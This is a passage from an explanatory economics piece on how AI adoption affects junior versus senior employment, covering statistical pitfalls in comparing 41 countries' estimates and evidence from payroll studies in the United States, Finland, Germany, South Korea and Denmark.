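A country's estimate is only useful with its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary from one random sample to another. The estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data. The five countries below are invented.

| Country | Estimate, in points | Standard error | 95% confidence interval | Reading |
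|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.9 | 0.4 | −2.7 to −1.1 | a clear fall |
| B | −1.9 | 1.5 | −4.8 to +1.0 | too uncertain to separate from zero |
| C | −4.0 | 2.5 | −8.9 to +0.9 | too uncertain to separate from zero |
| D | +0.1 | 0.3 | −0.5 to +0.7 | no fall of any size |
| E | +1.6 | 0.6 | +0.4 to +2.8 | a rise |

Countries A and B have the same estimate, but only A gives good evidence of a fall. The true effect in B could be anything from a small rise to a fall of more than four points, so it would be wrong to report that AI had no effect there. The evidence for no effect is much stronger in country D, where the interval is narrow and excludes anything close to the average fall.

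C has the largest estimated fall and some of the weakest evidence, as often happens with small samples. If an economy has only 40 affiliates in the sample and two of them close their training centres, the national estimate can change a lot.

People also tend to compare countries by whether each result is statistically significant, meaning that its interval excludes zero. This can mislead. Suppose the estimates for two countries are −2.4 and −1.4 points, each with a standard error of 1.0. The first is significant and the second is not, so a headline might announce that AI hurt juniors in one country and spared them in the other. The difference between them is one point, and if the estimates are independent its standard error is

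$$\sqrt{1.0^2 + 1.0^2} \approx 1.4$$

The confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1.8 to +3.8 points, so the data don't show that the two countries differ.

### What chance alone would produce

Even if AI had no effect on the junior share anywhere, about half of the 41 countries would show a fall, because chance is as likely to push an estimate down as up. About two estimates would be significant at the 5% level (5% of 41 is 2.05), on average one fall and one rise. If the estimates were independent, the chance of at least one significant fall would be roughly 65%.

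"Numerous countries" would be weak evidence if it meant only that many estimates were below zero. If there were no effect, about 21 of the 41 estimates would be negative by chance. Twenty-seven would be harder to explain, because 27 or more independent estimates would be negative by chance only about 3% of the time.

The opposite mistake is just as easy. Suppose adoption actually lowered the junior share by 1.9 points in all 41 countries, and each estimate had a standard error of 1.5 points.

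| Expected number of countries out of 41 | No effect anywhere | A fall of 1.9 points everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate below zero | 20 or 21 | 37 |
| Significant fall | 1 | 10 |
| Significant rise | 1 | 0 |
| Estimate not significant | 39 | 31 |

The true effect is the same in every country in the right-hand column, but about three-quarters of them show no significant fall, and four have estimates above zero. Someone who counted only the significant results would conclude that AI had reduced the junior share in just ten countries. In practice, the standard errors would differ between countries, and those with significant falls would tend to be the ones with many affiliates in the sample.

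Ranking the same 41 countries would be worse. With independent errors, the lowest estimate would typically be about −5.2 points and the highest about +1.4. Commentators would then look for reasons, perhaps in schools or labour laws, why juniors did so much worse in one country than in the other, even though the gap would come only from estimation error.

Researchers can check whether the estimates vary more than chance would make them. One standard statistic is

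$$Q = \sum_{c=1}^{41} \frac{(b_c - \bar{b})^2}{se_c^2}$$

where $b_c$ is the estimate for country $c$, $se_c$ is its standard error, and $\bar{b}$ is the average of the estimates, with more weight on the precise ones. If the true effect is the same everywhere and the estimates are independent, $Q$ should be about 40. A value above 56 would occur only about 5% of the time, and would suggest that the effect really does differ between countries. Without a result like this, a list of countries with large and small falls is little more than a list of samples with different luck.

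Even when the true effects do differ, an extreme estimate usually exaggerates. A common remedy is to pull each estimate towards the average, and to pull the imprecise ones furthest. If the average is −1.9, the true effects vary between countries with a standard deviation of 1.0, and one country has an estimate of −5.0 with a standard error of 1.5, then the adjusted estimate is

$$-1.9 + \frac{1.0^2}{1.0^2 + 1.5^2}\,(-5.0 + 1.9) \approx -2.9$$

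The country still has a larger fall than average, but the gap from the average is one point instead of three.

A stricter significance test reduces the risk of false positives. The simplest version divides the 5% level by the number of tests, so each of the 41 countries' estimates must be significant at about the 0.12% level. With a standard error of 1.5 points, an estimate would have to be about 4.8 points from zero to be significant, compared with 2.9 points under the usual test. This is sensible for establishing that the junior share fell in a particular country, but it is a poor way to judge how widespread the fall was, because it would miss most of the countries with a real fall of two points.

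### Why 41 countries are not 41 separate tests

These calculations mostly treat the country estimates as independent, but the estimates are linked because the same parent companies have affiliates in many countries. If a German engineering group adopts AI and appoints a data manager in each of its 25 foreign subsidiaries, the senior share rises a little in 25 countries because of one decision in Germany. Similarly, if a large non-adopter in the control group expands its graduate scheme worldwide, adopters would look worse for juniors in every country where it operates.

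The effect on precision can be large. If all the estimates have the same standard error and the errors of any two countries have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ countries carry as much information about the average effect as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, 41 countries are worth about eight. With 0.2, they are worth fewer than five. Nobody should assume that either number applies to Chandar and Klein Teeselink's sample, but some correlation is very likely in a study of multinationals.

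Correlation also makes false results cluster. If AI had no effect, studies like this one would still find about two significant results on average, but many would find none and a few would find eight or ten, most of them in the same direction. The chance of 27 negative estimates would also be higher than 3%, since one unusual group of companies could push the estimates for several countries below zero.

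The usual solution is to calculate standard errors by parent company, which economists call clustering. This treats all the affiliates of the German group as one source of evidence, wherever they are. Clustering by affiliate would overstate the precision, and clustering by country would miss the links across borders. A useful check is to remove the largest parents one at a time. If the fall in Brazil disappeared when one bank was removed, that bank would account for the result.

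Clustering corrects the margin of error but does not remove a bias that all the affiliates share, such as the effect of a worldwide reorganisation that accompanies AI adoption. Adding more countries would make the pattern look more convincing, but it would help separate the effect of AI from that of the reorganisation only if affiliates in some of those countries had not been reorganised.

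## Why junior job losses may run deeper in richer and more digitised economies

Business Standard reports Chandar and Klein Teeselink's finding that junior job losses "run somewhat deeper in richer and more digitized economies", but gives no figure, margin of error or definition of a digitised economy. The abstract of *How Does AI Change Labor Demand* omits this pattern, although it includes several results that the authors call only suggestive. This omission and the word "somewhat" suggest that the difference is modest and probably not among their most certain findings.

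### Junior jobs and the junior share can move differently

The finding is about the number of junior jobs, not the junior share. A country that loses fewer junior jobs than another can still have a larger fall in its junior share if its senior employment grows faster. In this invented example, both countries start with a junior share of 30%.

| | Richer economy | Poorer economy |
|---|---|---|
| Change in junior employment | −4% | −2% |
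| Change in senior employment | +5% | +9% |
| Junior share afterwards | 28.2% | 27.8% |
| Fall in the junior share, in points | 1.8 | 2.2 |

A firm's junior share can fall even while its junior employment rises. International Business Times' *AI Is Creating More Jobs For Experienced Workers* (2026) reports that senior employment grew by 31% and junior employment by 6% at American firms that adopted AI, based on figures from Revelio Labs, a workforce analytics company. A firm that began with 30 juniors and 70 seniors and grew at those rates would gain nearly two juniors, yet its junior share would fall by more than four percentage points. The reported figures appear to be raw growth rates, so they don't measure how much of the growth AI caused.

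### How certain a difference between countries could be

If the 21 richest economies in the sample lost 4% of junior jobs on average and the other 20 lost 2%, the loss would be twice as deep in the richer group. But if each country's estimate had a standard error of three percentage points, and the estimates were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the two-point difference would run from about 0.2 to 3.8 points, which only just excludes zero.

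Errors shared by all countries distort the gap between richer and poorer economies less than they distort the average loss. If adopting companies reorganised worldwide and cut 1% of junior jobs everywhere for reasons unrelated to AI, the average loss would be a point too large, but the gap would stay the same. A reorganisation could produce the gap only if it cut a larger share of junior jobs in richer economies. That is possible, since companies trying to save money can save most where salaries are highest.

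Differences in the effect of AI itself could arise at several stages. A simple way to write the proportional loss of junior jobs in country $c$ is

$$\text{loss}_c = e_c \times u_c \times r_c$$

where $e_c$ is the share of affiliates' junior jobs that AI could affect, $u_c$ is the fraction of those jobs in which affiliates really use it, and $r_c$ is the proportional cut in jobs where they do. With invented values of 50%, 60% and 10%, a richer economy loses 3% of its junior jobs. With 30%, 40% and 10%, a poorer one loses 1.2%.

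The gap between the two economies' losses is 1.8 points. Giving the poorer economy the richer one's exposure would add 0.8 points to its loss, and giving it the richer one's level of use would add 0.6. The remaining 0.4 points appear only when both change, because wider use has a larger effect where more jobs are exposed. So even perfect data would not give a single correct way to divide the gap between the two causes.

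### More jobs that AI could affect

The same software should remove more junior jobs in richer economies if more of their junior staff work in occupations exposed to AI. The World Bank estimated exposure in 25 countries with a combined population of 3.5 billion and found it much lower in low-income countries than in high-income ones, with middle-income countries in between. People in poorer countries do more manual and face-to-face work. Many also lack electricity or internet access, which limits exposure further.

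According to a separate World Bank article, stable white-collar jobs for graduates are especially scarce in developing economies. These economies have fewer entry-level office jobs for AI to replace, but this affects the percentage loss only if such jobs are also a smaller share of all junior jobs.

But exposure alone doesn't explain why juniors lose out. The World Bank found that older workers are the most exposed in wealthier countries, while exposure differs little by age in developing economies. If exposure simply destroyed jobs, older workers in rich countries should have lost the most. Exposure can therefore explain the junior losses only if AI also takes over tasks from juniors and makes seniors more useful, as Chandar and Klein Teeselink's occupational results suggest.

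Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026), in *Global Automation Atlas*, cover many more countries and allow a task's exposure to vary by country. They used a language model to assess 18,797 work tasks in each of 124 economies. A task counts as exposed if current technology could take over a meaningful part of it at a reasonable cost under local conditions. The exposed share of tasks ranges from 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China.

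Local conditions make a large difference even within an occupation. Garg and colleagues score automation from 0 (no credible automation) to 3 (extensive automation).

| Occupation | Average score, high-income countries | Average score, low-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and audit clerks | 2.91 | 1.85 |
| Accountants and auditors | 2.32 | 1.22 |
| Cashiers | 2.12 | 0.97 |
| Interpreters and translators | 1.70 | 1.07 |
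| Software developers | 1.62 | 0.66 |

Exposure generally rises with income, but China ranks at the top for exposure despite being a middle-income economy. Exposure varies especially widely among middle-income economies. If Chandar and Klein Teeselink's sample includes China, the estimate for China would help show whether junior losses follow exposure or income more closely, because its exposure predicts a large loss and its income predicts a middling one.

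It would not be a clean test, however, because the Atlas covers all automation, including industrial robots and ordinary payroll software. Garg and colleagues also record whether AI is central to automating each task. It is central for about 6% of all tasks in low-income countries and 43% in high-income ones, a steeper rise than for automation as a whole. This measure is more relevant to a study of generative AI, although it includes other kinds of AI.

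Garg and colleagues find that purely labour-replacing tasks make up a larger share of all tasks in high-income countries than in low-income countries, because low-income countries have so little exposed work. Among exposed tasks alone, poorer countries have a larger fraction where technology would mainly replace labour, while richer countries have more where it would mainly help the worker. This difference would by itself predict deeper losses in poorer economies, but it only partly offsets the greater exposure of richer ones. On balance, the estimates are compatible with deeper losses in richer economies.

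One weakness in this case is that a language model may rate a task as hard to automate in Burundi partly because its training data describe Burundi as poor, which would build some of the link with income into the scores. But this can't fully explain the scores, because they also track actual use. After Garg and colleagues removed the influence of GDP per person, internet use and region, the scores still correlated at about 0.5 with the work-related share of a country's ChatGPT and Claude use.

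The more serious weakness is that national averages include many workers unlike those at multinational affiliates. A foreign bank's subsidiary in Nairobi has reliable electricity, fast internet and the parent's software, and its junior staff do much the same work as their colleagues in London. Kenya's average exposure is lower because it also covers farmers and market traders, who do not work at such firms. Exposure probably differs much less between affiliates than between countries, so the job mix should explain less of the gradient than the national figures suggest.

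AI-exposed occupations can also gain jobs in advanced economies. Guarascio and Reljic found that between 2012 and 2022, these occupations grew most in the European Union's innovation leaders. However, almost all of that period predates ChatGPT, and the result covers whole occupations rather than junior workers.

### Deeper use of AI after adoption

Affiliates in more digitised economies may use AI more. Chandar and Klein Teeselink compare adopters with non-adopters, so a country's estimate depends on how much the affiliates of adopting companies use AI there, not on how many companies have adopted it. One adopting company's affiliate might have two marketing analysts who draft text with a chatbot, while another's uses AI to handle most customer emails. The second affiliate has far more reason to change its staffing.

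The best cross-country evidence on AI use at work comes from Europe. Henseke (2026), in *From Exposure to Adoption*, analysed a 2024 survey of about 36,600 workers in 35 countries. Overall, 12% used generative AI in their jobs, but the share ranged from under 3% in Bosnia and Herzegovina to about a quarter in Luxembourg. Workers in more exposed occupations used it more almost everywhere, though how much more varied greatly by country. In Romania and Portugal the difference was close to zero, so even people in highly exposed jobs rarely used AI.

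Henseke then examined which national characteristics were associated with a stronger link. The share of workers who use a computer all or almost all of the time had a correlation of 0.88 with the strength of the link. After controlling for computer use, the correlation was only 0.04 for GDP per worker but still 0.49 for workplace training. Exposed jobs seem more likely to become AI-using jobs in countries where people already work on computers and employers train them.

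This supports the "more digitized" half of Chandar and Klein Teeselink's sentence better than the "richer" half. It also helps explain why exposure alone is an unreliable guide. For example, a junior accountant in a firm that keeps its records on paper has an exposed job but little opportunity to use AI.

Wider use did not clearly change people's work, though. Workers who used AI were 13 percentage points more likely than similar non-users to report that technology had removed some of their tasks. But people whose jobs were already changing may also have been more likely to take up AI. The apparent effect disappeared when Henseke allowed for this by comparing groups of occupations across countries, using variation in AI use predicted from the occupations' exposure to AI and its use elsewhere in the country.

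The estimate for removed tasks is more informative than the one for newly created tasks. An increase of 10 percentage points in AI use lowered the share of workers reporting removed tasks by 2.5 points, with a 95% interval from about −5 points to zero, so widespread task loss is unlikely. For newly created tasks, the interval runs from about −2 to +4 points, so a sizeable increase remains possible.

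Neither result rules out an effect on junior jobs. The survey covers people in work, so a graduate who was never hired cannot report that AI removed a task. A senior employee who now uses AI instead of delegating to a junior might not report a lost task either, because the task was never part of the senior's job. Most of the interviews took place in the first half of 2024, whereas Chandar and Klein Teeselink follow staffing until March 2026.

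*Firm Data on AI*, the executive survey that Werner described, measures AI use by firms rather than by workers. It covers only advanced economies, so it can't show whether firms in poorer countries use AI less intensively after adopting it.

Junior employment could have fallen further in richer countries because affiliates there had used AI for longer, even if the yearly effect was the same everywhere. If an affiliate's junior employment falls by 1.2% for each year of use, for example, the loss is 1.8% after a year and a half and 3% after two and a half years. Companies with many affiliates in rich countries may have adopted earlier, or a head office may have sent its software to those affiliates first. Comparing countries at the same number of years after adoption would reduce this problem, but only if the researchers knew when each affiliate got the software, not just when the parent first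 advertised for it.

Deeper use of AI is the best-supported explanation, because there is direct evidence that digitised economies use AI more in exposed jobs. But there is no evidence that this additional use removes more junior jobs.

### Higher junior wages

A junior analyst costs a company much more in Zurich than in Manila, while an AI subscription costs roughly the same in both. Replacing junior work with AI should therefore pay off sooner in richer countries.

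The size of the savings weakens this argument. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), a study of firms that replaced labour with AI, estimates that AI cost 20 to 25 times less than the labour it replaced. If AI can do a piece of work for a twentieth of what a person costs in a rich country, it would still cost half as much as a person where wages are a tenth as high. On running costs alone, replacement would save money in both places. However, the estimate comes from work that firms had chosen to hand to AI, so it may not apply to a typical junior job.

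Wages matter more when a company first has to connect AI to its systems and reorganise the work around it. The time needed to recover that cost is

$$\text{payback in years} = \frac{F}{n(w - c)}$$

where $F$ is the set-up cost, $n$ is the number of junior jobs replaced, $w$ is the annual cost of each junior, and $c$ is the annual cost of AI for the same work. If set-up costs $200,000 and AI replaces five juniors at $2,500 a year each, the payback takes about ten months where a junior costs $50,000. Where a junior costs $8,000, it takes more than seven years.

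A local company with cheap junior staff might never make that investment, but a multinational's head office may already have paid most of the set-up cost for the whole group. If connecting one more affiliate costs $20,000, the payback period in the low-wage country falls to about nine months. High wages therefore explain differences between ordinary firms better than differences between foreign affiliates.

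Henseke's European results also give the wage explanation little support. After accounting for computer use, GDP per worker, a rough stand-in for wages, was unrelated to how strongly AI exposure led to AI use. But companies can use AI to help staff as well as to replace them, and wages should affect decisions to replace staff more than decisions to help them. A direct test would compare junior job losses in the same occupation and company across countries with different junior pay.

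Differences in how pay responds to AI could also matter. If employers in some countries can cut starting salaries when AI takes over part of the work, they may keep more junior jobs. In Denmark, Bonin and colleagues found that wages did not respond to adoption and that firms adjusted entirely through employment. Without comparable studies in poorer countries, it is impossible to tell whether firms there adjust more through pay.

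### Work moved to cheaper countries

A company could also use AI to move junior work to another country. Translation tools and automatic summaries make it easier for a team in Kraków or Bangalore to answer customers in Germany. The German affiliate would lose junior jobs and the cheaper one would gain some. Losses would then look deeper in richer economies even if the company employed as many juniors in total as before.

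The average result limits how much of the pattern relocation can explain, because moving a job from one affiliate to another does not reduce the total. But an unweighted average of percentage changes can be negative even when no jobs are lost. Suppose five junior jobs move from a German affiliate with 50 juniors to an Indian affiliate with 200. Junior employment falls by 10% at the German affiliate and rises by 2.5% at the Indian one, so the average change is −3.75%. Weighting the affiliates by size would give zero.

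AI could equally have the opposite effect, because much of the work in multinationals' service centres abroad is highly exposed to AI. A company that automates its centre in Manila would cut more junior jobs in the Philippines than in Germany. Chandar and Klein Teeselink's finding suggests that this was not the main pattern in their sample, but it does not show that jobs moved from richer countries to poorer ones.

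A researcher could test whether relocation explains the deeper losses in rich countries by adding up junior jobs across all of each parent company's affiliates, including those in its home country. If losses in rich countries came with gains in the same occupations elsewhere in the group, relocation would be a good explanation. The count would still miss work moved to outside contractors. Neither the abstract nor Business Standard reports such a test, so relocation remains plausible but unsupported.

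### Differences in employment protection

Rules that make dismissal expensive should slow job losses. But they do not imply a clear link between income and job losses, because rich countries' rules differ so much. American employers can usually dismiss staff easily, while French employers face much stricter rules. Employment protection could explain the gradient only if adopters in the sample's poorer countries found it harder to shed junior staff than adopters in the richer ones.

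Dismissal rules also matter less if companies adjust by not hiring. The Danish adopters in Bonin and colleagues' study cut recruitment rather than turning to layoffs. Banque de France's *Generative AI* finds that young people's permanent hires in France fell more in exposed occupations, while contract terminations declined too. Fewer departures can offset much of a hiring cut. For example, if an affiliate that normally hires and loses 20 juniors a year instead hires 15 and loses 16, its junior employment falls by only one.

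Strict dismissal rules might even increase the loss of junior jobs. Where dismissal is expensive, a company that isn't sure it will need an analyst in three years takes a bigger risk by offering a permanent contract, so it may leave the post empty. The losses then fall on newcomers rather than existing staff. Since employment protection could push junior losses in either direction, it is a weak explanation for larger losses in richer countries, though it may well affect how quickly losses appear in a particular country.

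### Why 41 countries cannot separate income from digitisation

Rich countries tend to be digitised, and digitised countries tend to be rich. A researcher who wants to know which matters can put both into one equation:

$$b_c = \alpha + \beta_1\,\text{income}_c + \beta_2\,\text{digital}_c + u_c$$

Here $b_c$ is the estimated effect on junior employment in country $c$, $\beta_1$ is how much that effect varies with income when digitisation is held constant, and $\beta_2$ is how much it varies with digitisation when income is held constant. $u_c$ covers everything else. Separating income from digitisation requires countries where the two diverge, such as a rich country with little computer use at work. The more closely they move together, the fewer such countries there are.

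If both measures are standardised, the standard error of each coefficient is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n(1-\rho^2)}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of $u_c$, $n$ is the number of countries, and $\rho$ is the correlation between income and digitisation. The table assumes a spread of three percentage points and 41 countries.

| Correlation between income and digitisation | Standard error of each coefficient, in points | Countries needed for the same precision as with no correlation |
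|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 41 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 80 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 216 |
| 0.95 | 1.5 | about 420 |

With a correlation of 0.9 between income and digitisation, the study would need more countries than exist to separate their effects. If digitisation were the whole cause, and each standard deviation of it deepened the junior loss by one point, a researcher who looked only at income would find that each standard deviation of income deepened the loss by 0.9 points. One who included both would estimate digitisation's effect at about one point, with a standard error of 1.1, which is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

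Whether income or digitisation appears to matter more can also depend on how well each is measured. GDP statistics exist for almost every country, while digitisation is harder to define and surveys measure it in different ways. If the digitisation measure is poor, an analysis will attribute part of digitisation's effect to income, because income is fairly closely correlated with true digitisation.

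Garg and colleagues had the same problem in a larger sample of 68 countries. GDP per person and internet use were the two best predictors of how much work was exposed, but the researchers advise treating related predictors as a group because their separate contributions are hard to distinguish. Henseke's near-zero correlation of 0.04 for GDP per worker doesn't rule out a moderate link with income, because with 35 countries the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.3 to +0.4. The result also concerns the use of AI, not job losses.

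Both measures may reflect other national differences. *Artificial Intelligence as a Labor Market Shock*, a study of national unemployment rates, found that unemployment was already following a different path before 2018 in countries more exposed to AI. Chandar and Klein Teeselink's control affiliates prevent much of this kind of error in each country's estimate, but not in the comparison between countries, where schooling, industry and labour law all vary with income.

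Data quality probably varies with income too. In poorer economies, parent companies' software may reach fewer affiliates, or the records may misclassify more juniors. Either problem could make junior losses look deeper in richer economies even if they were equally deep everywhere that companies use AI.

Comparing affiliates within a country would avoid part of the problem. Two affiliates in Brazil face the same national income and labour law, but one may keep all its records online while the other still relies on paper. If adoption led to greater junior job losses at the first, national income could not explain the difference. The researcher would need to measure how digitised each affiliate was before it adopted AI, since adoption often brings new data systems. The affiliates compared would also need to have similar junior work.

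## What payroll and official records show in single countries

National payroll and tax records provide a partial check on the cross-border results, because employers have to report everyone they pay, including workers whom online career profiles tend to miss. But researchers in each country have asked a slightly different question from Chandar and Klein Teeselink's, which explains some of the apparent disagreements.

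### Young workers, junior workers and exposed work

Payroll records usually contain a date of birth but no reliable measure of job level, so most studies that use them compare age groups. Chandar and Klein Teeselink appear to compare job levels. The two comparisons can give different results, as in the following hypothetical office of 100 people, 30 of them juniors in their twenties.

| Change at the office | Share under 30 | Junior share |
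|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% |
| Five junior posts go to career changers in their forties | 25% | 30% |
| Five of the juniors get promotions | 30% | 25% |
| Ten experienced people over 40 join | 27.3% | 27.3% |

The promotions would show up only in a study of seniority, and the switch to older recruits only in a study of age. People also move out of an age group as they get older. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked whether this had distorted their American results and found that the rate had not changed meaningfully.

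People of the same age can also be at different career stages in different countries. Kauhanen and Rouvinen (2026), in *AI Has Not Impacted the Youth Labor Market in Finland*, sometimes extend their youngest group to 30 because Finns tend to be older when they start work after graduating.

Most of the national studies also compare occupations, not firms, so their results include employers that have never used AI.

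| Country | Young workers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 22 to 25 | more and less exposed occupations |
| Finland | 22 to 25 and 26 to 30 | more and less exposed occupations |
| Germany | 20 to 24 or 20 to 29 | more and less exposed occupations |
| South Korea | 15 to 29 | each industry with the year before |
| Denmark | under 30 | firms that adopted AI in 2023 and firms that did not |

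### United States

Brynjolfsson and colleagues use records from the payroll company ADP. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. They sort occupations into five groups by AI exposure and compare the two most exposed groups with the other three.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace:

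$$1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 0.19$$

A young person who becomes an electrician instead of a bookkeeper lowers employment in more exposed work and raises it in less exposed work, so the 19% shortfall isn't the share of exposed jobs that AI has destroyed. If each group began with 100 young workers and ten moved from more exposed to less exposed work, the shortfall would be 18%, although nobody had lost a job. In the ADP data, growth in less exposed work offset most of the decline. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 2%, while employment in every older age group grew.

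There is also no sign of job losses across the whole economy. Employment in the sample rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The gap among young workers comes from reduced hiring. Firms hired fewer young people into exposed occupations, while those already working in them left their jobs less often than before.

Both the payroll records and the 41-country study show a relative decline in employment of the youngest or most junior workers in exposed work, but their results for experienced workers differ. In the ADP data, employment of experienced workers grew at similar rates in more and less exposed occupations, whereas Chandar and Klein Teeselink found that senior employment grew at AI-adopting firms and shifted towards exposed occupations.

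Both results could be right if adopters recruit experienced people from other firms. Suppose adopters and non-adopters each employ 100 seniors, and three move from non-adopters to adopters. The adopters then have about 6% more seniors than the non-adopters, but the total number of senior jobs is the same, so a study of occupations would find no change. Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't test this because ADP removes firms' names, which prevents the researchers from identifying the firms that use AI.

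As a substitute, they looked at how much people in each state use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19% in the states with the heaviest use, and fell least in those with the lightest use. This is consistent with AI adoption reducing young workers' employment, but states that use a lot of AI also differ from the others in many other ways.

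Data on how people use Claude provide better evidence on the mechanism. Where users mostly hand over whole tasks, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 10% for each standard deviation of this kind of use. Where users mostly work alongside the model, employment in that age group showed no clear decline, and employment of workers aged 41 to 49 grew by about 2% more per standard deviation. This is close to Chandar and Klein Teeselink's account, in which AI takes over juniors' tasks and makes seniors more useful.

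Brynjolfsson and colleagues rightly describe their findings as early indicators rather than causal estimates. The gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations is about 18 percentage points for the youngest group, but it falls to 9 when they account for the share of graduates in each occupation. Education may be a rival explanation, since the pandemic disrupted schooling. It may also be part of how AI affects work, if AI is best at what people learn in a classroom.

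The gap was also changing before ChatGPT. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed ones between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and have since lost about 30. About 13 points of that loss reversed the pandemic boom, and the other 17 took exposed occupations below their 2018–2019 position. A return to normal should have ended by late 2022, but the gap kept widening for more than three years after that.

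The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations for the youngest workers was only 2.2 points between 2022 and 2024, with a confidence interval that includes zero, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP data. The gaps in the two sources are similar in professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points, and differ mainly in education, health and public administration. Changes to the survey's population weights may explain some of the difference. Even so, 19% is probably too high for the country as a whole.

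### Finland

Kauhanen and Rouvinen repeated the American analysis with Finland's Incomes Register, a nearly complete tax database of wages. They studied about 1.29 million private-sector employees a month, up to September 2025.

They found no lasting gap between more and less exposed occupations in any age group. Employment of 26- to 30-year-olds slipped after 2023, but by similar amounts in both kinds of occupation. Within the same firms, employment of young workers had, if anything, grown more in the more exposed occupations.

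The earlier end date can't explain the contrast with the United States, where the shortfall had already reached 15% by July 2025. Low AI use isn't an obvious explanation either, since 37% of employed Finns used generative AI at work in 2025. Kauhanen and Rouvinen think structural and policy factors protected young Finns, but a study of one country can't show which ones.

Finland is rich and highly digitised, so this result fits poorly with the idea that junior losses are larger in such economies, though one exception doesn't refute it. The result also doesn't show what happened at Finnish firms that adopted AI. If adopters hired fewer young accountants and other firms hired more, the register could show no change in accountancy as a whole.

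The Finnish data also show how much a workforce can age for other reasons. Employment of people aged 50 and over rose by nearly 20% between October 2022 and 2025. In a hypothetical workforce with 20 people under 30, 45 in mid-career and 35 aged 50 or over, that growth alone would lower the share under 30 from 20% to about 18.7%. The comparison with control affiliates in the 41-country study should account for most ageing of this kind.

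### Germany

Two German institutes published results within a month of each other in 2026, and at first sight they disagree.

*KI bisher kein Jobkiller, aber Berufseinsteiger zunehmend betroffen* (2026), from IAB, the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency, found that full-time employment of 20- to 29-year-olds had fallen by 1.2 percentage points more in highly exposed occupations than in less exposed ones since 2022. The link is not statistically significant, though it has strengthened over time. The researchers attribute most of the decline in young people's employment to the weak economy.

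ifo Institut's *Frühindikator zeigt starke Wirkung von KI auf Berufschancen von Einsteigern* (2026) introduced an indicator that covers 140 occupations. It shows falling employment among young entrants in exposed work and stable employment overall. Ancsy (2026), in *A mesterséges intelligencia rontja a pályakezdők álláskilátásait az ifo gazdaságkutató szerint*, a Hungarian news report, gives the figures. In the most exposed occupations, the number of full-time workers aged 20 to 24 fell from 279,000 in mid-2022 to 239,000 in early 2026, a drop of about 14%. The institute puts the shortfall at about 34,000 people, so it would otherwise have expected roughly 273,000. That is a shortfall of about 12%, not far from the American one.

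The age bands probably explain much of the difference. If people aged 20 to 24 made up 30% of everyone in their twenties, a 12% shortfall among them would lower employment in the wider group by nearly 4%. For that figure to be only 1.2%, employment of 25- to 29-year-olds would have to do about 3.6% better in exposed occupations than elsewhere. This is plausible because the American gap also shrinks quickly with age, from about 18 points at 22 to 25 to about 5 points at 26 to 30. The two institutes may also define exposed occupations differently.

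The German evidence on older workers is closer to the 41-country study than the American evidence is. IAB found that employment grew by almost 6 points more in highly exposed occupations among people in their thirties, and by about 5 points more among those aged 40 to 64. If age is a fair guide to seniority, experienced workers in Germany moved towards exposed work, as Chandar and Klein Teeselink found for senior staff at AI-adopting firms.

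IAB also finds a negative link between AI exposure and young people's employment in manufacturing and in occupations that don't normally require a degree, whereas the usual account focuses on graduates.

### South Korea

The Korean figures look the most dramatic and are the hardest to interpret. Park (2026) reports in *Young workers hit hardest as AI automation slashes jobs in Korea* that about 191,000 fewer people aged 15 to 29 had jobs in July 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Ministry of Data and Statistics. The information and communications industry lost 74,517 young workers, its steepest drop since comparable figures began in 2014. Professional, scientific and technical services lost 23,640. Together, the two industries accounted for 51.3% of the decline.

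Park attributes the decline in these industries to AI, but the figures only compare one July with the previous July. South Korea's young population is shrinking, which lowers the number of young workers even if the share of young people with jobs stays the same. For example, in a country with 3.5 million young workers, a 3% fall in the young population would reduce that number by about 105,000.

A shrinking population should affect most industries, though, so it can't easily explain why the losses were so heavy in information and communications. A slump in that industry could explain them, and one way to test this is to check whether employment of older workers there also fell. If it stayed steady or grew, as in Germany's exposed occupations, an effect of AI would be much more believable.

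The figures also come from a household survey, not payrolls, so the method isn't precise enough to justify a count as exact as 74,517.

Park also cites a Bank of Korea estimate that 51% of Korean jobs have significant exposure to AI. About 27% of workers are in highly exposed jobs where AI is unlikely to complement them, which leaves roughly 24% in exposed jobs where it could. These estimates don't measure job losses or AI adoption, so the Korean evidence is compatible with the 41-country result but adds little support for it.

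### Denmark

Danish researchers can link official payroll records to firms' own reports of AI use, so their work is the closest national counterpart to the 41-country study. Bonin and colleagues compared firms that first reported using AI in 2023 with firms in the same industry that reported no use. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) put the sample at about 4,000 firms and 800,000 workers in *Prompting Change*, slides from an earlier stage of the project.

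For each firm, they estimated a trend from its employment in 2021 and 2022 and extended it to 2025. In simplified form, the gap in month $t$ is

$$\text{gap}_t = (a_t - \hat{a}_t) - (n_t - \hat{n}_t)$$

where $a_t$ and $n_t$ are the logarithms of employment at adopters and non-adopters, and $\hat{a}_t$ and $\hat{n}_t$ are the values their earlier trends predict. The gap was about 6% two years after adoption and 11% by late 2025.

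A firm's employment can fall below its earlier trend while still growing. If a firm grew by 6% a year before 2023 and by 3% a year for the next three years, it would end up with 9% more staff, but about 8% fewer than if it had kept growing at 6%. The slides show employment growing at both adopters and non-adopters, so the average adopter grew more slowly rather than shrinking.

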